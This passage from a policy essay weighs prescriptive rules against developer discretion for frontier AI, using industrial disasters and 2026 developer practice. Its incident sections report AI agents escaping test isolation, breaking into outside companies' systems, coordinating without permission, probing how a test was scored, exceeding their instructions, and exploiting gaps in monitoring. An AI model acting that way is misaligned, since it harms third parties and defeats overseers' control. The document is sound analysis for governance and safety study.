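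Charles Woolfson was much more critical, arguing in Times Higher Education that the industry had used the language of "goal-setting" to win wide discretion and had dismissed any specific target as "old-fashioned". The managers in HSE's survey feared a return to prescriptive rules more than any other drawback of the new regime. That fear fits Woolfson's account, but managers who sincerely thought detailed rules had failed on Piper Alpha would have felt it too.

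### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. For the MAX, the fourth generation, Boeing changed the size and position of the engines. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), these changes led Boeing to add software called MCAS so that the new aircraft would handle like the earlier ones. In some conditions, MCAS pushed the nose down automatically, and it could do so on the reading of a single sensor. The FAA (2022) listed this reliance on one sensor as the first safety issue in its review of the aircraft.

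DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that two 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air's in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines' in March 2019, killed 346 people. Investigators suspected that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, to force each aircraft down.

The FAA had certified the MAX in 2017, but Boeing's own employees had done much of the checking on the FAA's behalf. The main technical inquiry into this arrangement was the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Most aviation authorities delegate such checks, and the panel thought that even extensive delegation could be safe with adequate oversight.

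The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had too few specialists, and some of its engineers had limited knowledge of key parts of the aircraft. The panel was told of signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Like the pollution auditors in Gujarat, those employees were paid by the company they were checking.

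A 2020 report by a US House of Representatives committee described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA.

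Rules contributed to the accidents, along with what looks like a failure of discretion. The FAA requires manufacturers to reassess only the parts of an aircraft they change and the parts those changes affect. Some of the rest can stay under older requirements. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process. The process worked for separate changes but didn't adequately address their cumulative effects, how the systems worked together or how pilots would react.

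Boeing designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. During certification, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it became much more aggressive, but didn't consistently update the safety analyses. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that decides on training never fully understood what the software did.

Some of the mistaken assumptions came from the regulator. FAA guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls, but the crews on the two flights didn't respond as assumed. FlightGlobal quotes the panel's finding that MCAS used a control surface "in a new way that the regulations never accounted for".

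The House committee argued that the regulatory system was flawed because the Boeing 737 MAX had complied with the rules and two of the aircraft had still crashed. The Joint Authorities panel agreed that compliance doesn't guarantee safety, but was less sure that Boeing had fully complied. It asked the FAA to recheck the MAX against three specific rules and said that Boeing's fragmented documents made compliance hard to assess. The case is good evidence that following a process can leave a serious hazard in place, but the evidence that the aircraft met every requirement is weaker.

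The FAA was also slow to change its approval when new evidence arrived. Nine days after the first crash, it ordered a new procedure for pilots but let the MAX keep flying. It grounded the aircraft in the United States three days after the second crash.

Still, the certification system that approved the MAX had an excellent safety record. The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, put the worldwide rate over five years at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, and counted only one death of an American airline passenger in more than ten years. A regulator that abandoned detailed aviation standards because of the MAX would probably cause more deaths than it prevented. Aviation's rules draw on decades of crash investigations, and frontier AI standards would start without a comparable record.

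### A submersible that nobody had to approve

On 18 June 2023, the submersible Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. One of them was Stockton Rush, the head of OceanGate, which had designed and operated it. Titan's hull was made of carbon fibre, which is unusual for a vessel that carries people so deep.

Builders of deep-diving submersibles usually submit them to a classification society, a private body that checks the design and construction against its own rules. OceanGate declined to do so, and argued in 2019 that classification was too slow for innovative designs and did little to prevent operators' mistakes, which it said caused most accidents. No government agency required classification, so the company alone decided whether its design and construction were safe enough.

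OceanGate's own director of marine operations, David Lochridge, also raised concerns about the hull in 2018, and the company fired him. He complained to a federal workplace safety agency, but it didn't investigate in time to stop the dives.

The US Coast Guard's Marine Board of Investigation concluded in 2025 that the Titan submersible disaster was preventable. It blamed OceanGate's inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection, and a workplace in which staff feared for their jobs if they raised safety concerns. The board also criticised the weak regulation of novel submersibles. The National Transportation Safety Board found that year that OceanGate had not tested Titan adequately and didn't know how strong it was. Sensors on the hull had recorded signs of damage after a dive in 2022, but the company misinterpreted the data and kept diving.

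OceanGate knew more about its product than any outsider did, which is the advantage that supporters of discretion attribute to developers, but it didn't use that knowledge well.

Rush also risked his own life on the decision, because he was on board. The threat of a lawsuit could have added little to his incentive to get it right. Commercial pressure probably affected his judgement, but so did his confidence in the design.

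Classification societies had no established rules for carbon-fibre hulls that carry people, so an inspector couldn't have just checked Titan against a list of requirements. But the inspector could still have demanded more tests or refused to certify it. In 2019, the classification society DNV GL certified another new submersible, Limiting Factor, for repeated dives to the deepest parts of the ocean. Its titanium hull was easier to assess than carbon fibre, but the example still counts against OceanGate's claim that classification and innovation are incompatible.

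### Rules that workers called impossible

Governments often respond to a disaster by enforcing the rules more strictly, assuming that the rules were good and the people who broke them were wrong. *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations* (Mascini, 2005) tested that assumption in a Dutch factory that made coke, a fuel for steelmaking. Mascini spent a month with its work shifts in 1995. In 1998 he collected questionnaires from 104 employees and interviewed 69.

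The employees followed most rules without hesitation. When they broke one, they gave three kinds of reason:

- **Effort.** A mechanic had moved his fire extinguishers to another oven when he remembered two bolts that still needed grinding. He ground them without the extinguishers, because fetching everything back would have taken half an hour.
- **Pressure from above.** During a breakdown, an inspector welded near gas equipment without the usual permit, because his superiors wanted production to resume.
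- **"Impossible" rules.** A repairman saw no point in spending half an hour on forms and equipment for a three-minute weld when there was already a fire hose beside him.

Mascini blames the workers only for the first kind. The third kind was the most common, and in those cases the workers denied they were taking a risk. Their supervisors disagreed, but some broke the same rules when they did the work themselves. One always told his staff to turn off a gas supply, but often left it on when he was alone because he trusted himself to react in time.

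The rules may have been unnecessary, or anyone who does a dangerous job may begin to feel in control of it. Mascini thinks both happen. He cites a study of power-line electricians who left off some of their safety equipment because it blocked their view and slowed their reactions. Wearing all of it could have made them less safe.

The coke workers' confidence may have been misplaced, though. The managers had volunteered for the study because the factory's accident rate was above average despite heavy spending on safety, and Mascini didn't measure whether the workers' exceptions led to injuries. His interviews are good evidence that rules can fit a job badly, but they don't show how often the workers were right.

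When an AI developer's engineers resist a prescribed test, a standards committee should ask them why, since they may have noticed that the test no longer measures anything useful. But their objection needs more checking than that of a repairman who works without a required fire extinguisher. The repairman is likely to be the first person burned, whereas an engineer who skips a break-in trial puts others at risk, such as a hospital.

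### Judging decisions after the disaster

Mascini argues that inquiries tend to judge the people they investigate too harshly because investigators know the outcome. He cites the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 with seven people on board. The usual explanation was that managers had broken safety rules under pressure to launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan worked mainly from documents written before the launch and concluded that the managers had been conforming to their organisation's culture. That culture required scientific proof, and the engineers had only a vague suspicion that cold weather was damaging the rocket's seals.

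In the release case, a developer whose rules let staff act only on statistically significant results would likewise ignore the six extra break-ins. Vaughan's account suggests that enforcing such rules more strictly would make the problem worse.

Cullen told an offshore safety conference in 2018 that he was struck by how often warning signs had preceded major accidents. He is surely right about the accidents, and the 1977 leak in Ohio and the 2012 simulator test both look like obvious warnings now. But Mascini quotes the reply that similar warnings also occur in organisations that never have a disaster. Suppose ten projects in 1,000 end in disaster, and someone wrote a worried memo beforehand in nine of those ten. If someone also wrote one in 400 of the 990 safe projects, the chance of disaster is about 2.2% for a project with a memo, compared with 1% for all projects. That difference justifies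 investigating the memo, but it doesn't make a manager who doubted it reckless.

Studying only successful organisations has the opposite problem. Researchers on "high reliability" studied organisations that had avoided accidents, such as American aircraft carriers, and credited their policies, but some of those organisations may just have been lucky. A frontier developer with a clean record could easily credit its own policies in the same way.

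### Comparing the four disasters

| Case | Did the rules fit the design? | Could an outsider refuse? | Did approval end the search for hazards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | They paid too little attention to small leaks | Yes, but the regulator was preoccupied with issuing licences | Largely: a similar leak elsewhere changed nothing |
| Piper Alpha | They were too narrow to cover how the platform was managed | Yes, but the same department promoted production | Partly: inspections missed a failing permit system |
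| 737 MAX | They hadn't anticipated MCAS | Yes, but the regulator knew too little about it | Partly: later changes to MCAS got no full reassessment |
| Titan | No established rules covered the hull | No | There was no approval, and the company misread its own warnings |

The rules fitted badly in all four cases, but only Titan was entirely new. MCAS was one function on an aircraft with a fifty-year history, and the valve at Three Mile Island was ordinary equipment. An AI developer that gives an existing model the ability to run programs on its own could create a similar problem. If a rule required the developer to retest only the new feature, it might miss what the feature does in combination with the model's existing knowledge of hacking. Requiring the developer to repeat the break-in trial on the whole system would be safer.

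In three of the cases, a regulator had the legal power to say no but lacked the knowledge, staff or inclination to use it. Legal independence wasn't enough either. Congress had separated the NRC from the promotion of nuclear power in 1974, but an NRC commissioner told Kemeny's inquiry that he still thought the agency was "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". A law that gives an AI regulator a veto therefore also needs to give it staff who can understand the tests and access to models.

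On the third question, the cases support a duty that continues after approval. The offshore regime came closest, because operators had to keep following the procedures in their safety cases or risk prosecution. For AI, such a duty could require a developer to reopen its assessment whenever it finds a new attack. Abolishing the standard would be a poor way to keep developers looking for hazards. OceanGate had no standard it could point to having met, yet it kept diving after its own sensors had recorded damage to the hull.

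## How AI developers' own safety judgement has performed

Frontier AI developers have much the same freedom as OceanGate had, and by late 2026 they had a record of using it. They had published safety policies and rewritten them several times. At two companies, models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers. Developers had also paused training and held back a model they could have sold.

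A developer that judges badly may have lacked information, had a motive to decide as it did, or both. As a rough test, it made an error of knowledge if it would have chosen differently had it known what it learned later. It made an error of incentive if it would have chosen differently with no rivals, or if the harm had fallen on itself.

### How developers set their own limits

A typical policy names some dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, and describes what the developer will do when a model crosses it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, two of which are cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. Its most serious level is "Critical".

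Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.0 of a document that the company first published in 2023. It has four thresholds:

- helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make chemical or biological weapons;
- helping expert teams to make new weapons of this kind, with the potential to do far more damage than Covid-19;
- having enough access and independence inside an AI company or a government to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely;
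- automating research, which for AI means squeezing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

These thresholds are much vaguer than a 10-point limit on break-ins. A model crosses the first threshold if it can "significantly help", and Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy were more specific. In October 2024, the company dropped a rule about how much computing power to use to draw out a model's abilities, and another requiring a sixfold safety buffer between tested models and the threshold. It said that specific methods go out of date and that nobody yet knew how to calculate the right buffer. It also extended the time between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led to hurried testing. These reasons concern what was known about testing, and Schuett and colleagues would recognise them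 as grounds for preferring principles to rules.

But Anthropic (2026) also lists on its website ways it fell short of the first version of its safety policy. It finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area hadn't designed its tests to establish the buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible, and then changed the rules on the testing interval and the buffer. Anthropic didn't need a regulator's approval for either change, though a regulator might well have agreed to both.

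The developer's discretion matters most when a model is close to a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it then used for automated AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution beyond what its policy required, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. The updates may be sensible, but Anthropic both defines the thresholds it has to stay below and measures its models against them.

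Some revisions have tightened the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to approve the outside reviewers of its risk reports.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic explained that overall risk depends on several developers. It argued that if one paused while the others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

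Anthropic replaced it with promises that depend on what its competitors do. These promises apply, for example, when Anthropic has a very capable model but can't yet make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have such a model | To delay for as long as necessary, unless it loses its significant lead |
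| Every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk | To delay until it matches their protection |
| One competitor has found a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy cheaply | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind | No promise to delay |

The last situation is the one Anthropic feared when it changed the policy. It is also where a promise to pause would hurt the company most and where outsiders would most want one. A later revision made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but this does not commit it to pausing.

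Anthropic's own explanation suggests that incentives drove the change. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This argument does not depend on Anthropic having found that its models were less dangerous than it had thought.

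An Anthropic board member described the company's old approach as tying the company to the mast, a reference to Odysseus, who had his sailors bind him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But Odysseus told his crew to ignore his later orders, while Anthropic's board could release the company whenever it chose.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. That seems fair for the pause pledge. But changing the pledge could still have been the right decision, because pausing alone might have made nobody safer. Armstrong and colleagues' racing model gives this some support, because in it a team that chooses more safety than its rivals mostly increases the chance that one of them wins.

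OpenAI had written a similar escape clause ten months earlier. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as it appeared.

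The conditions are better than nothing, and the requirement to announce any change is valuable. But suppose the weakest developer's safeguards stop 60% of attempts at misuse and OpenAI's stop 90%. OpenAI could weaken its own to 70%, still be more protective than that developer, and argue that the overall risk had hardly changed because attackers could already use the weaker product. A third company with safeguards at 80% could make the same argument. Each step might look reasonable to the company taking it, even as safeguards across the industry weakened towards 60%.

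### How outsiders score the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from AI, publishes the best-known scorecard, the *AI Safety Index*, twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and a survey of the companies, with evidence up to 3 June. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the final scores are averages. The two-page version of the index gives these results, on a scale where an A is worth 4.

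| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not included | F | 0.33 | F |

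Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth, so its fall may reflect a slight change in one reviewer's opinion. The large gaps between companies are more informative, though they partly reflect how much each company discloses. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and Mistral objected that the method doesn't suit companies whose models anyone can download and modify.

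The reviewers graded the companies against the reviewers' own idea of good practice, which is stricter than the companies' promises. Several reviewers have long warned about catastrophic AI risk, and a panel of sceptics would probably have given higher marks for "existential safety", where no company scored above a D+. The reviewers' factual findings depend less on opinion. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them conditional on what competitors did. OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's internal safety advisers. It was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

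The December 2025 edition covered eight companies. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five leading companies took part in the survey for the first time. More disclosure has therefore come alongside weaker commitments to stop. This makes sense if publishing a document costs a company much less than delaying a product.

Checks against a company's own promises are rarer. Anthropic says it will pay an outside reviewer about once a year to examine whether it followed its main procedures, but the review won't cover whether the results were safe. It also sets itself public goals and grades its own progress. In October 2026 it declared one goal complete nearly three months early, after building an automated system to find ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes how the company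 compared the system with the findings of outsiders it had offered rewards for the same task. Even when a company grades itself, a goal with an external comparison is harder to fudge than a phrase like "significant help".

### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models on its own network. Its staff had reduced the models' usual safeguards and were relying on isolation from the internet to contain them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models communicated through channels they weren't supposed to use, exploited weaknesses in shared systems, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible.

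The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis in August. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents (AI models acting on their own through software tools) had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In METR's view, the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI wrongly judged that isolation was enough, partly because few people had seen so many agents cooperate without permission. The company has since acknowledged that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone for its most capable models.

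Other parts are harder to excuse as ignorance. According to Coulton, the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research systems more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of test environments. Even allowing for hindsight, a model's earlier escape from a test is much stronger evidence of danger than a memo from a worried engineer.

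OpenAI concluded in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the monitoring it already used for its commercial products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It hadn't applied that monitoring to the research where its least tested models ran. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new system needs about 20% more computing power. OpenAI may have held off monitoring its research to save that computing power, or its staff may have trusted the isolation. Better information might have been enough to prevent an error that came from misplaced trust, whereas a wish to save computing power would mean that a motive contributed to the error.

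Anthropic made a similar mistake. Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude* notes that on 30 July the company disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and entered real companies' systems without permission. A fourth came to light later. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026) adds that an external partner was running the tests. The people responsible believed the models could attack only simulated targets, but someone had set the tests up wrongly. This looks mostly like an error of knowledge, since Anthropic gained nothing from the break-ins. It also shows that having an outsider run a test does not necessarily make it safe.

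OpenAI then overestimated its containment a second time, despite having strong reasons to get it right. In September, after weeks of work on containment, one of its research models used a configuration mistake to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws through which they could escape and reach the live internet.

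Outsiders have had to rely heavily on developers for news of these incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, only a day after identifying its own agents as the likely attackers, but Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days earlier. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of them might never have found out if OpenAI had not reviewed its own records.

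OpenAI also limited the independent analysis by asking METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week includes the attack but not the earlier period in which OpenAI missed the warnings. In a public inquiry into an oil platform, the company under investigation would not choose which dates to examine.

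### Stopping without being made to

The same companies have sometimes been cautious at considerable expense. In April 2026, Anthropic released its model Mythos to only a handful of trusted organisations because the model was very good at finding security flaws.

OpenAI went further in August, pausing a type of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release and keeping its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research. OpenAI also adopted a rule for alerts about serious security violations. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This sets the default in advance, so engineers don't have to decide under deadline pressure whether an uncertain alert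 justifies a pause.

By then OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. In September it began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. It later shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model didn't reliably keep to its authorised tasks in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives GPT-6.1 as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

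The GPT-6.1 case is the best evidence for leaving decisions with developers. OpenAI itself found that the model tended to exceed its instructions, before any customer was harmed, and gave up a planned launch. A regulator with a fixed test for hacking ability might have missed this tendency, because a model can score within the test's limit and still do things nobody asked for.

The pauses are weaker evidence. The one in August followed an attack on another company, and the one in September followed another escape. They show that OpenAI can stop after an accident, which is less demanding than stopping before one. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI said that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit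 while hiding from its monitors. That may be right, but on 22 October METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

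An announced decision to withhold a model is also easier to observe than a failure to withhold one. If OpenAI had overruled its advisers and released a dangerous model that caused no visible harm, the public would probably never have heard about it. One withheld model therefore shows that a developer can refuse a profitable release, but not how often developers refuse when they should.

A company that pauses alone comes under pressure to catch up. The PYMNTS headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* describes one developer slowing down while a competitor speeds up. A developer can probably absorb the loss from a two-week pause, but if it stopped for a year while its competitors carried on, it might have no customers left.

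### What developers say about competition

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators employee-level access, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Anthropic adopted the first proposal on its own and has since given six outside researchers that access.

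In November, Amodei (2026) went further and called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants laws that require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and regulate the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. He still thinks that stopping development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

Amodei believes competition can also make companies better. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", careful companies attract better staff, and rivals copy their practices to compete for recruits. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Competition for recruits could plausibly lead companies to publish safety research or reward people who find flaws, but it has done little to protect pledges to pause, which four leading companies had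 weakened by mid-2026. Candidates may care about those pledges too, but losing a lead would hurt a company more than losing a few recruits.

OpenAI's Lehane has also asked Congress for mandatory requirements, and Anthropic wrote in its policy that the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to judge every frontier developer's safety arguments. Anthropic's stated reason for wanting common rules matches what it did without them, when it withdrew a demanding promise because it expected others not to make the same one. Leading companies may also want rules that would burden smaller rivals, and may call for legislation as an easier alternative to slowing down.

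The pressure increased in November, when Anthropic sold shares to the public and ended its first day of trading worth $1.75 trillion. Amodei promised that day to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe. He compared AI's acceleration to a car that used to travel at 60 miles an hour and could now reach 200, and suggested driving at 90. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) also reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, which would be about 120 miles an hour if 60 was last year's speed.

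Anthropic has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' interests against the public good, so it has more room than most companies to disappoint investors, though nobody yet knows how much. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. Regulators have at least as much reason as investors to test this.

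### Remedies for each kind of error

More detailed rules would probably have done little to prevent the errors that came from not knowing enough. A committee writing a containment standard in early 2026 would have known less than OpenAI did about how hundreds of agents might cooperate, and OpenAI was wrong twice. Sharing information faster looks more promising. OpenAI's agents were already breaking out of tests in the spring, and Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's misconfigured tests went back to April. If either company had noticed its problem and been required to report it to a common body within days, the other might have checked its own tests before July. A regulator could enforce this kind of process requirement without being able to design a secure test itself.

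Reporting wouldn't restore Anthropic's pledge to pause, because Anthropic already understood the danger when it withdrew the pledge. A better estimate of the risk wouldn't have changed what its competitors were likely to do. A binding minimum standard for all developers could change their behaviour, because no company would lose its competitive position by meeting it. OpenAI's clause about rivals would also matter much less if no rival could legally release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

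Fixing the missing monitoring at OpenAI probably requires both remedies. A law could require a developer to protect its research with safeguards at least as strong as those it uses for customers. The developer would still choose the safeguards, so the regulator could rely on the developer's expertise, but the developer could no longer save money by protecting its most dangerous models the least.

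A minimum standard of this kind would have to leave room for decisions like OpenAI's to stop the release of GPT-6.1 because of something its own staff had noticed. If passing an official test had been enough to allow the release, the people who wanted to launch in October would have had a much stronger argument.

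## Whether tests of AI systems are good enough to be written into law

A performance-based standard is only as good as its test. A test needs at least five properties before a law can let its result decide whether a developer may release a model:

1. It measures the danger that the law is about.
2. Different testers get the same result from the same model.
3. The result still means something when developers, or the models themselves, are trying to influence it.
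4. It can still tell models apart for as long as the rule lasts.
5. Its limit corresponds to an amount of harm.

Most published AI tests lack several of these. Researchers usually design them to compare models, which is a much less demanding job.

### Does the test measure the danger?

The invented break-in trial has a real counterpart in biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a set of tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions.

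Four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three-quarters. The trial would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

AI models already outscored experts on some written biology tests. In the laboratory, though, they often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A law that relied on the written tests would probably have been based on an overestimate of how much these models helped beginners.

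Even in a laboratory trial, the same models would have passed or failed a 10-point limit depending on which outcome the law specified.

| Outcome in the trial | With AI | Internet only | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | -1.4 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.5 |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 17.2 |

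Hong and colleagues chose the first outcome as their main one before the trial began. A law would also have to set the main outcome in advance, or developers could pick whichever result suited them.

Computer-based trials are cheaper. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) recruited 10 people without a science background and 47 with one to work through biology tests on a computer. But this kind of trial can't show whether anyone could do the physical work.

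Many of the best-known AI tests measure skill at mathematics, programming or puzzles, so they are even less directly related to any particular danger. Developers still treat results on some of them as signs of more dangerous abilities, and the tests' faults are unusually well documented.

### Would another tester get the same result?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. For the lower score, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. For the higher one, the testing software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long conversations.

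Astra's score also depended on how much reasoning testers allowed. On the first set-up, it scored 17.5% at the "low" setting and 62.7% at the maximum.

News coverage confused the two set-ups. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a widely repeated comparison put Astra's 99.9% beside the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the less favourable set-up. TNW admitted making the same mistake.

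A test of whether an AI system is dangerous should use the best set-up that an attacker could build. Finding that set-up can be hard even for the developer. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's low scores until it found two settings that tripled them. A regulator with less experience of the model might have recorded the low scores without investigating further.

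Different testers can get similar results when they use the same set-up. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, reports that it reproduced OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 on a programming test by running the model through OpenAI's own coding program. A law could therefore get consistent results by prescribing the set-up in detail.

But a prescribed test set-up can go out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs a mathematics test called FrontierMath. In November 2025 it raised the limit on how much text models could use per problem tenfold, because newer models kept reaching the old limit, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. If a law had fixed the old limit, every tester might have agreed on a score that was too low.

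### Tests that developers or models try to beat

SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 real software problems. A model solves a problem if its code passes a set of hidden checks. Experts reviewed every problem before OpenAI published the test in 2024. But OpenAI later re-examined 138 problems that models often failed, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole test. For example, some checks required a function name that was not in the problem description.

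A model can pass some tests if the answers were in its training data. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce some of a test's original solutions or problem statements, which had evidently been in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Models had gone from passing 23.3% of the public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had checks so weak that an incomplete solution could pass.

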